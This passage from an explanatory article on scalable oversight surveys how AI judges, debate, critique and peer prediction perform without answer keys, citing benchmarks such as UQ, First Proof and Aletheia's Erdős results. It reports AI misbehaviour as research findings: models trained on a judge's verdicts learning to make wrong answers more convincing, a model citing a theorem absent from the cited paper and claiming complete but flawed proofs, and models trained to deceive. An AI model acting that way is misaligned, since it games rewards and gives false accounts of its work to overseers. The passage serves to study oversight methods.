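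The researchers partially tested the first worry. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. The models still did much better than AlexNet. People can easily classify such images, though, so the test doesn't show what would happen on a task that nobody can do.

Bowman and colleagues defend sandwiching on practical grounds. When they wrote, no AI system broadly exceeded human ability, so researchers couldn't test oversight of one directly. With sandwiching, experts could catch mistakes before they had real-world consequences. The design can also rule out methods, since there is little reason to expect a method to work on questions nobody can answer if it can't help non-experts with questions that specialists answer easily.

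This is a good reason to run the experiments, but a failure doesn't always count against the underlying idea. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate about hidden stories worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. A few months later, Khan and colleagues got strong results on the same kind of task with GPT-4-Turbo, after selecting its most persuasive arguments. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their own judges did poorly partly because they were trained to answer questions, not to judge debates. A failure is therefore evidence against a method as carried out with particular models, and it counts more heavily against the method itself if it persists with better debaters and judges.

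A success is weaker evidence, because the method may depend on something that harder tasks lack, such as a verifiable quotation or a critic known to be reliable. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had fixed the method in advance and the gain persisted as they widened the gap in ability. In mathematics, they could also test oversight on problems beyond human ability by withholding a proof checker's verdicts on results that people had failed to prove.

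## What happens when AI judges work without an answer key

In the oversight experiments, someone always knew the answer, even though the overseer didn't. When nobody knows it, we can't tell whether an AI judge's verdict is right until an expert has worked through the candidate answer. Experts have now done this for several hundred answers to research problems.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes its questions from Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people answer each other's questions. The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites and kept the 33,916 that were at least two years old and had plenty of views and votes. Language models then removed questions that looked vague, easy or impossible to settle, and people chose 500 of the remaining 7,685. Most are about science or mathematics, but some are about programming or identifying a half-remembered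 science-fiction book. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some questions had gone unanswered only because few people had tried to answer them.

### Nine verdicts per answer

Their judge put each candidate answer through three checks:

1. It guessed from the answer what the question had been, and compared its guess with the real question. This catches answers to some other question.
2. It looked for false statements, arithmetic mistakes and faulty logic.
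3. It decided whether the answer was correct and complete.

The judge ran each of three checks three times, and an answer passed only if all nine verdicts were favourable.

To compare this pipeline with simpler judges, the researchers needed questions with known answers. They took 500 from *Humanity's Last Exam*, had five models answer 100 each, and kept the answer key out of the judges' prompts. Only 65 of the 500 answers were right. The counts below follow from the published percentages. (The totals for o3 are slightly under 500.)

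| Judge | Answers accepted | Right answers among them | Precision | Share of right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 13% | 91% |
| OpenAI's o3, simple prompt | 246 | 51 | 21% | 78% |
| o3, nine verdicts | 71 | 22 | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine verdicts each | 40 | 16 | 40% | 25% |

Stricter judging raised precision but also rejected most of the right answers. The two-model judge gave the correct verdict 85.4% of the time, but a judge that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time. Adding more rounds didn't help either. When o3 made each check five times, its precision fell to 26%.

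The judges were also unreliable at ranking models. Nie and colleagues had six judges of varying strength rank the answering models, and between them the judges put four different models first. Only the strongest judge reproduced the true order.

### Ten confirmed answers

Eight models then attempted the 500 unsolved questions. The pipeline passed 193 of their 4,000 answers, or about 5%. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, with passing answers to 15% of the questions. At least one answer passed for 144 questions. Experts, including some of the people who had posted the questions, checked 91 of these and confirmed answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the pipeline missed because it used models that were good at reasoning but not built to search the web.

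Of the 91 questions that were checked, 10 (11%) had a correct answer, well below the 31% and 40% on *Humanity's Last Exam*. But it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so wrong answers are probably overrepresented among the 91. Depending on how many of the 53 unchecked questions had a correct answer, the share for all 144 could be anywhere from 7% to 44%, so we can't be sure that precision fell.

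The judge behaved differently on the unsolved questions, though. On the exam, o3's nine verdicts let through 11% of the wrong answers, and the stricter two-model judge 5.5%. On the unsolved questions, the pipeline passed only 4.8% of all answers, right and wrong together, so it must have accepted a smaller share of wrong answers than either judge had on the exam. Correcting the 4.8% with the exam's error rates would have given a negative share of right answers.

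Nie and colleagues had reason to expect the judge to work on unsolved questions too, because their judges were about as accurate on 30 more questions from Stack Exchange as on the exam. But those 30 questions already had accepted answers, so the test showed only that the judges performed similarly on two sets of solved questions.

### Seven hundred open problems

Google DeepMind tried a harder task with a stronger system, Aletheia, a mathematics research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. One part writes a proof and another, the verifier, criticises it. These steps repeat until the verifier accepts the proof or the system stops without one. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia between 2 and 9 December 2025 on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. The verifier passed 212 answers.

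Mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed and 63 (31.5%) technically correct. Only the 13 mentioned earlier (6.5%) were correct and answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Most of the first-round graders weren't specialists in the problem's field, and the researchers accepted some mistakes in exchange for speed.

The other 50 technically correct answers solved the wrong problem. In most cases, a technical term had several standard meanings and Aletheia chose the wrong one, because the researchers hadn't given it the definitions on Bloom's site. In others, a mistake on the website or in Erdős's papers had made the problem too easy. A verifier that checks only whether the proof establishes the statement will pass all of these answers. An answer key would have exposed many of them, since it records what the asker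 meant.

Even the 13 good answers had to be checked against the literature, which took longer than checking the proofs. Eight of the problems turned out to have been solved already. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but further searching and advice from outside experts reduced this to five, three of which settled only part of a problem. The experts thought none of the five would merit a research paper by itself.

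### Why a good verifier passes so many wrong proofs

Most of the proofs Aletheia's verifier checked were probably wrong, because the problems were hard. Suppose the system writes one proof for each of the 700 problems and 70 of the proofs are right. A verifier that accepts 90% of right proofs and 22% of wrong ones would accept 63 right proofs and about 139 wrong ones, close to what the mathematicians found. If it accepted half as many wrong proofs, still only 48% of the proofs it accepted would be right.

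The back-and-forth between the two parts of the system makes this worse. Suppose a verifier accepts only 5% of wrong proofs, but the system can try ten times at a problem it can't solve. If the attempts are independent, there is a 40% chance that the verifier accepts at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In practice, each new attempt responds to the verifier's last criticism, so the revisions remove the mistakes the verifier can detect and leave the rest.

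Nobody graded the proofs the verifier rejected, so we don't know how many of them were correct. The reported results therefore give its precision but not its true-positive rate.

### Later systems

Aletheia was much more accurate two months later. In February 2026, Feng, Jung and colleagues ran two newer versions on the first ten problems from First Proof, the project built on unpublished proofs (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*). Both versions answered only the same six problems. Experts judged four of one version's answers and five of the other's to be correct, for a combined 9 out of 12, or 75%.

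Better models and better scaffolding (the software that runs them) probably explain part of the improvement, but the problems were also different. A mathematician had recently proved each First Proof result and knew what the question meant, which was not guaranteed for the Erdős problems. Twelve answers are also too few to estimate the size of the gain reliably.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a more recent figure, from OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics papers. It reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model and released results on 372. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which together make up just under 5% of the results. That is a minimum, because people had barely begun to read the papers. The figure also doesn't measure the accuracy of an AI judge alone, because 42% of the results came with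 a complete Lean proof, whose correctness doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

Some recent success rates depend on AI judges. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that solved eight problems, whose solutions experts checked, and then worked through four large collections of open problems. For three of the collections, the number solved is an estimate based partly on language models' assessments.

### What developers believed about their proofs

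First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, lets us compare what developers thought of their proofs with what others found. The contributors kept their own solutions encrypted until the deadline, so the developers had to assess their models' work without an answer key.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. Its staff chose the best of several attempts on some problems, and they used ChatGPT to help with verification. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company initially thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading First Proof's official comments and other mathematicians' analysis. By 20 February it thought at least five of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct, and several others were still under review.

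One version of Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced a proof of problem 7 that passed its own verifier. In a final review, Gemini asked for minor fixes, which the system made, but the proof was still critically flawed. It relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that partly describes a space's shape, that can fail for spaces that aren't finite in a certain sense. First Proof's official comments on the problem described the same fallacy, so anyone who had them knew to check for it.

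An AI checker without an answer key had more trouble. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used the flawed proof to test a checker built on GPT-5.4. The submission contained two arguments, and the second relied on the first. The researchers deleted the second argument and added an assumption that specialists take for granted, because otherwise the checker could easily have objected to something other than the real error. They could do this only because they already knew where that error was.

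Experts without a key can disagree too. Three outside specialists called Aletheia's proof of problem 8 correct before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had doubts. Feng and colleagues then collected seven opinions, five of them favourable. All seven experts agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a proof with such sketchy steps counts as publishable after minor revisions.

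### What thirty referees found

The first batch had no formal grading, and the Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the AI solutions nearly impossible to check. For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers recruited the thirty referees mentioned earlier, who reviewed 39 submissions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one.

*First Proof Second Batch* gives the decision on each one. The editors rated 5 submissions essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12, so 17 passed. They asked for major revisions to 3 and rejected 19. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, which uses the same model along with others and spends far more computation, passed on six of nine. (A technical fault lost its tenth answer.)

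In at least five of the 19 rejected submissions, the system said that its proof was incomplete, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the system was fooled by its own proof. Other submissions were confidently wrong. For a problem by the mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that would have immediately given the result, but the Guth paper it cited contains no such theorem. On a problem about random processes, the same model claimed to have a complete proof, but it had misquoted a result that holds "almost everywhere" as if it held everywhere. The referees thought a non-specialist would struggle to find this mistake. OpenAI's prompt had told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which would not have encouraged it to admit failure.

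The referees also noticed that AI proofs often worked through the routine parts in great detail but rushed the hardest step. Such proofs are harder for an AI judge to assess, because a proof that is mostly careful looks careful overall.

Having the human proof didn't settle every case. A reference proof shows a judge what is true, but the judge still has to be able to follow a new argument. ProofCouncil's flawless solution to the problem about random processes used a different argument from the human proof, and three systems found three different correct answers to a problem in combinatorics. A judge that only compared submissions with the reference proof could have rejected all four. On another problem, the referees spent a lot of time on a claim that one submission had wrongly attributed to the literature. They concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

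Referees' verdicts can serve as withheld answers for testing AI judges, but there are few of them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built such a test from the second batch. It excluded one system whose proofs were full of errors, then kept only submissions on which the referees agreed. That left 16 proofs, 3 correct and 13 flawed. Because only 3 were correct, the judge's decision on any one of them changes its true-positive rate by 33 points.

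### A penalty for wrong proofs

For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers let referees give negative scores to incorrect proofs, while a blank answer scored zero. This gave systems a reason to judge their own work before submitting it. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems at a cost of $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven at a cost of $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

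Anthropic's entry, Siege, uses Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), it declined to answer five problems and submitted proofs for the other five. Three were right, and two failed despite the penalty. Humanize, built on the open model Kimi K3, got none right, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

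Jiang and colleagues warn against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. But the best systems' proofs are now right far more often than the ones Aletheia's verifier passed in December 2025. A judge as good as that verifier would therefore look much better on these problems now. On problems that today's systems usually fail, it would probably look about the same as Aletheia's verifier did.

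### When the verdict becomes the reward

Training adds a difficulty that none of these tests had, because a model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn what the judge will accept. The models in UQ weren't trained on the judge's verdicts.

Rewarding a model for matching an answer key requires a key for every training task, but the model can then raise its reward only by matching the key more often. If the reward comes from a judge without a key, the model can also raise it by making its wrong answers more acceptable to the judge. On tasks the model can't learn to solve, this is the only way it can raise its reward.

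Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far this can go. The tasks were grade-school word problems from a set called GSM8K, and the main model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that acted as both student and judge. One round of training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model judged each answer without a reference.
3. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question.
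4. A training method called direct preference optimisation made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The model had to answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off, which kept it from getting many answers right. Zhou held back the correct answers to 1,319 other questions and used them only to measure the results. After two rounds, the share of answers to those questions that the judge passed had risen from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were actually correct had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

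A control experiment shows that the judge's reward caused this. When Zhou kept everything else the same but rewarded answers that matched the key, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy stayed flat and accuracy rose by 3 points. Under the judge's reward, the wrong answers were shorter on average and no more elaborate. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

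Selection can cause the same problem without any training. Zhou had a smaller Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then choose the best one. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the share that worked only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the share the judge passed and the share that worked grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

### How large the gap can get

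Zhou derives a limit on the gap from the formula for a judge's reported score, given in the first section. If a share *a* of the answers is right, subtracting *a* from the reported score gives

gap = (false-positive rate × (1 − *a*)) − ((1 − true-positive rate) × *a*).

The subtracted term can't be negative, and the false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap is at most 1 − *a*. A judge can overstate a model's accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. If a model is right 20% of the time, the judge can overstate its accuracy by at most 80 percentage points.

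Zhou compares this limit, worked out from each model's accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, allowed to reason | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

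The limit follows from arithmetic and would hold for any judge. In the experiment, training pushed the gap to more than 90% of its maximum in the two settings where the model was usually wrong. By definition, models often fail on frontier tasks, so these tasks leave a lot of room for this kind of error.

The effect doesn't appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both student and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. The effect was also smaller with Llama-3.1-8B, because it was a stricter judge of its own answers to begin with. A company that trained one model this way without a problem could easily have one the next time.

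### Three judges that had to agree

A natural precaution is to require several judges to agree. Zhou showed answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training to judges from three model families, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. An answer passed only if all three accepted it. In the run with the smallest effect, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. Averaged over three runs, it accepted 65% after training.

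The panel failed mainly because each judge had become easy to fool, even though the model had trained against only one of them. Shared errors, discussed two sections ago, played a smaller part. After training, the three judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92), close to the 55% that Zhou measured.

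Using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%.

Zhou's explanation is that all of these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge becomes more likely to accept them, and any rule that counts favourable votes will pass more of them. The argument assumes that no judge becomes less likely to accept an answer as it looks more plausible, which may not hold for a judge that works out the solution itself.

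### Answering before judging

Telling a judge to work out the solution isn't enough. Zhou instructed the Qwen judge to recompute each answer and reject any it was unsure about, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample from the trained model. Zheng and colleagues had seen the same problem with GPT-4.

Zhou then let the judge see the candidate answer but made it write down its own final answer before comparing the two. Its false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012. Hiding the candidate answer until the judge had finished worked about as well. On all 1,319 questions, the judge then accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones.

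A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The Qwen judge solved 93% of them, so its limit was 0.07. When Zhou merely told it to recompute, its false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times the limit, so it can't have been solving the problems independently.

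The method also worked as a training reward, in that the model no longer learned to mislead the judge. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test sample. But the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

### A judge that could already solve the problems

In Zhou's remedy, the judge writes its own answer key. The same Qwen model that got 21% of the questions right as a student could solve 93% of them as a judge, largely because the fixed answer format had limited the student's performance. A company training a frontier model rarely has a judge so much better than the student.

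In the coding experiment, judges chose among 16 programs. When they had to write their own solution first, the gap fell from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 0.588 to 0.637 for the weaker 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of its own solutions wrong.

Suppose a judge can solve only 5% of a set of research problems. The upper limit on its false-positive rate is 0.95, which offers almost no protection, although the actual rate would be lower unless the judge and the student tended to make the same mistakes. The judge would also reject nearly all the right answers, because it can match one only when it has solved the problem itself, so a student would get no reward for solving a problem that the judge can't.

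The models tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the full training experiments used only grade-school mathematics and a set of factual questions. Larger judges may be harder to fool, though the arithmetic behind the gap does not depend on model size. The remedy also requires a final answer that can be compared exactly, such as a number. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines, so a judge that had written its own proof would still have to check whether the other was correct.

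## Methods for judging answers without a reference

A judge that writes its own answer first can't help much on problems it usually gets wrong, because its judgment is only as reliable as that answer. Other methods can be used even when no human or AI knows the right answer. They rely on what people can still supply, such as a ruling on one disputed step or a specialist's knowledge that a certain option is wrong. These methods matter most where no proof checker or later outcome can settle the question.

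### Answers that survive criticism

A critic can show that $295 is the wrong answer for Benjamin's bill by pointing out that $100, $90 and $90 don't add up to $295. Nobody has to work out the whole bill to check this. Marro and colleagues use the term "witness" for evidence that proves an answer wrong and that a person can check by looking at a small part of the answer. Other examples are a counterexample to one step of a proof and a test case on which a program fails.

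Their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, is meant for situations in which at least one of four conditions holds:

1. People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough for the best models.
2. People can't get reference answers, because they can't check the ones that models propose.
3. People can't judge whole answers.
4. People can't tell whether a question is hard or just badly posed.

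Models therefore do most of the work:

1. One model, the questioner, writes a question and its own answer.
2. All the other models look for flaws in both. A single confirmed flaw removes the question.
3. A second model answers the question. If it can't, the questioner wins.
4. The questioner either accepts the answer or claims that it is wrong or too obscure to check.
5. The two models can debate the claim, with up to five turns each.
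6. The remaining models vote on the claim. If they disagree, a person decides.

An answer counts as correct unless the voters or the person uphold a claim against it. The person sees the claim, the evidence for it and the debate, and doesn't have to know whether the rest of the answer is right. In the experiment, the people who ruled on claims had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models.

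The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each had to write one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and try to answer the others' questions. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only 8 areas, while the four strongest models did so in all 44. The voters unanimously upheld 566 of the questioners' claims that an answer was wrong or obscure, unanimously rejected 10, and left 44 to people. People spent about 90 hours in total on rulings, which may include time spent on another 125 claims from preliminary work.

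The resulting ranking put the four strongest models well ahead of the other four. Its rank correlation with the models' scores on three mathematics contests was between 0.82 and 0.85. Telling the two groups apart would be enough to produce most of this correlation. The strong models scored above 80% on all three contests and the weak ones below 30%, so a method that only separated the groups, and ordered the models within each group at random, would have an average correlation of 0.76.

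The ranking also barely changed when weak models such as GPT-3.5 made the final rulings instead of people. But people had decided only 44 of about 1,900 results, so different rulings could hardly have changed it.

### Why survival doesn't establish correctness

An upheld criticism shows that an answer is wrong, but the absence of one shows only that nobody found a convincing objection. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this and say such an answer has merely "survived scrutiny". In their experiment the scrutiny was sometimes weak, because only the model that asked a question could criticise another model's answer to it, and GPT-3.5 asked some of the questions.

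Some wrong answers survived. Marro and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it judged 160 of the pairs (4.2%) contradictory. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Contradictions were common in pairs involving GPT-3.5 (about 15% to 18%) and very rare between two frontier models (at most 0.4%). They take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. But if frontier models tend to make the same mistakes, their wrong answers won't contradict each other.

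Like any judge's approval, survival is weaker evidence that an answer is right on hard questions, where most answers are wrong. The method can also reject right answers, because a correct answer loses if the voters agree that it is too obscure to check. And it only works for tasks where mistakes can be found in specific parts of the answer. A bad ten-year research strategy may not contain a single step that anyone can show to be wrong. But researchers can later rerun the same questions with stronger critics and withdraw answers that no longer survive.

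### Specialists who rule out options

A cardiologist may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what is wrong with the patient. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses this kind of partial knowledge to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researcher picks one specialist at random and asks whether the option in her field is correct. If she says yes, the researcher has a reference answer. If she says no, she has excluded one wrong option. The researcher then counts how often the model picked an excluded option.

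Let *A* be the model's accuracy, and let *r* be the rate at which it picks the excluded option. When the model is right, it can't have picked the excluded option, because that option is wrong. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options. If the excluded option is drawn evenly from these, the chance that it is the one the model picked is 1 / (*K* − 1). So

*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1),

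which rearranges to

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *r*.

With four options and a rate of 8%, the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08, or 76%. The formula works even if the model picks some wrong options much more often than others.

Exclusions carry less information than reference answers, so the researcher needs 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* of them to match the precision of one reference answer. That is about 3.6 for the model in the example, but 71 for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. An exclusion also reveals little about whether any one answer is right. In the example, an answer that avoids the excluded option is right 83% of the time, compared with 76% for all answers.

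### When exclusions are uneven or wrong

Picking the specialist at random spreads the exclusions evenly across the wrong options. The paper warns against asking people to exclude the most plausible wrong option instead. Suppose the model is right 76% of the time, and half of its mistakes are the most plausible wrong option. The model then picks the excluded option 12% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 64%. If people instead exclude the most absurd option, which accounts for one in twelve of the model's mistakes, the model picks it 2% of the time and the formula gives 94%.

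The formula also assumes that specialists never exclude the right answer. If 5% of the exclusions in the example are mistaken, the model picks the excluded option 11.4% of the time (0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.76), and its estimated accuracy falls to about 66%.

The researchers tested the formula on questions with known answers, using a program instead of specialists to exclude wrong options at random. On medical exam questions, 300 exclusions gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7% for GPT-5-nano, the same as the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average was within a point of the key's 78%, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points. This confirms the formula, but doesn't show how often real specialists would exclude the right answer. The researchers also used exclusions to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise several model calls,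 and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three sets of questions.

A less obvious limit is that the method doesn't help with questions where the specialists can't judge even their own options. If every specialist can reliably say whether her own option is right, asking all *K* of them reveals the answer. The method therefore suits questions that no one person can answer but a group of specialists could, and it avoids having to consult the whole group each time.

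### Checking for contradictions

If a forecaster gives both the Republicans and the Democrats a 60% chance of winning the next US presidential election, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong. We can tell this without knowing who will win, but we can't tell which forecast is wrong or whether both are.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed in 2023 to test superhuman models by checking whether their answers are consistent with each other. They found that Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person, sometimes gave a position and its mirror image different chances of winning. GPT-4's forecasts also contradicted each other.

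*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended this to ten logical checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Another requires the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B if A happens to equal the chance that both happen. For example, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing the lower house and a 40% chance of becoming law if it does, the chance of both must be 20%.

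One of their two measures of inconsistency is the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. With the election forecasts above, a bettor could sell the forecaster a bet on each party, at 60 cents per bet. Each bet pays $1 if its party wins, so the bettor receives $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

To check whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, the researchers used questions with known outcomes. They tested 2024 models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured how strongly each forecaster's inconsistency correlated with its error.

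| Measure | Prediction-market questions | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A and B | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, for comparison | 0.55 | 0.38 |

(The first three rows use the betting measure.)

The check on the chance of A and B predicted forecasting error well on both sets, but the check on opposites correlated with it in the wrong direction on the second. The ten checks combined predicted forecasting error only slightly better than the models' MMLU scores did. Much of the correlation may therefore exist because better models are both more accurate and more consistent.

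Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction. This reduced contradictions of that kind, but didn't reliably reduce other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes several of the consistency checks, even though its forecasts are uninformative. Similarly, a model that gives $295 for Benjamin's bill however we phrase the question is perfectly consistent, even if $295 is wrong.

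The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028. These can already expose contradictions in a model's forecasts, but we won't know whether the most consistent forecasters were also the most accurate until the outcomes are known.

### Critiques of critiques

Checking a criticism of a long proof may be easier than checking the proof, because the critic has already found the important steps. If so, checking a criticism of that criticism may be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions.

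At the first level, a critic reads two answers to a question, explains what is right or wrong with them, and gives their own answer. At the next level, another person reads both answers and two such critiques, then gives their own answer. The third level adds two critiques of those critiques. In some tests people did every step, and in others an AI model wrote everything except the final answer. The table shows how often the person's final answer was right.

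| Questions | Who wrote the earlier material | Person answers alone | Judges answers | Judges critiques | Judges critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | people | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| English reading | people | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |
| Harder mathematics | Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| Harder English reading | Qwen2.5-72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

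When people filled every role, each level raised accuracy, but higher levels also use more labour. Judging two critiques takes five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final judgment), so the fair comparison is with a vote among five people who answer independently. On school mathematics, the vote was right 81.8% of the time, and judging the critiques gave the right answer 90.6% of the time. On civil-service reasoning questions, the figures were 83.6% and 85.9%, a difference that could easily be chance with 64 questions per set.

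The results with AI-written material are weaker evidence for going beyond the first level. Reading the model's answers helped people a lot, but further levels helped in some cases and hurt in others. People's gain over the model was also modest. On the harder mathematics, the model's answers were right 63.3% of the time, and people who judged them reached 68.8%.

The researchers also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This makes sense for comparing levels, but it excludes the questions that matter most at the frontier, where every answer the model gives is wrong. Their tests with models in every role show what may happen on such questions. When both of the original answers were right, Qwen2.5-14B's first-level critique gave the right answer 98.4% of the time. When one was right, this fell to 55.5%, and when both were wrong, to 1.1%. Further levels didn't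 help when both were wrong. For these models, higher-level criticism was mostly a way to choose between existing answers, and it didn't work very well. Wen and colleagues found little gain with the larger Qwen2.5-72B either. On the harder mathematics, its accuracy was 63.3% when it answered the questions itself, 61.7% when it judged answers and 64.1% when it judged critiques.

### Predicting other people's answers

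When a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, it makes 4 full turns. The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but going around the large circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can predict that many others will say 3, while someone who believes the answer is 3 is unlikely to predict that anyone will say 4. So a person who can't do the geometry could still find out who understands it by asking everyone to predict the others' answers.

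Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this idea, known as peer prediction, to language models. (In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues note that the circle puzzle appeared in the 1982 SAT, an American college admission test, and that the person who set it got the answer wrong.)

Asking models for predictions has an obvious weakness, because a model could predict the others honestly but lie about the question itself. The method therefore scores only the answers. It uses an additional model, called the expert, which can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. The expert estimates the probability of model T's answer, first without help and then after reading model S's answer. Model S receives the score

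log P(T's answer, given S's answer) − log P(T's answer).

If reading S's answer raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 40%, S scores log 4, or about 1.39. If it makes no difference, S scores 0. The method repeats this for every pair of models and averages the scores.

Earlier work on peer prediction proved that no single model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest, if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how their answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove that this remains approximately true when the models' prior beliefs differ, as long as there are many models and their beliefs come from the same population. Neither result applies to models that collude.

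The researchers tested the method on 37,079 questions, using the known answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The expert was about a sixtieth of Llama's size. This retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than retraining on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters. In another test, they told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. Ordinary judges did worse than chance at telling the honest copies from the deceptive ones when the model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction became more reliable as the gap in size grew.

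The results against deception are encouraging, but they don't show that the method can find answers beyond the models' knowledge. The same training had little effect on models that hadn't been taught to deceive. The deceptive models were also following instructions or earlier training, so they had no plan to coordinate their lies.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem for frontier work. If all the other models answer that the circle makes three turns, a model that confidently explains why the answer is 3 may help the expert predict their answers very well. A model also isn't rewarded for reporting a discovery that no other model has made, because it doesn't help the expert predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group larger and more diverse, but describe this as closer to a heuristic than a robust solution. Diversity is also hard to achieve if the best models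 increasingly make the same errors.

### What each method still needs

| Method | What people must still be able to do | Which errors it misses | Did the test use known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of criticism | Rule on a narrow claim of error | Errors that no critic finds or can demonstrate | Not for the ranking itself, but the researchers compared it with contest scores |
| Partial expert knowledge | Say whether an option in their own field is right | Most individual errors, since it measures average accuracy | Yes, to create the exclusions |
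| Consistency checks | Say how the answers to different questions must be related | Errors that don't contradict the model's other answers | Yes, except for the questions about events up to 2028 |
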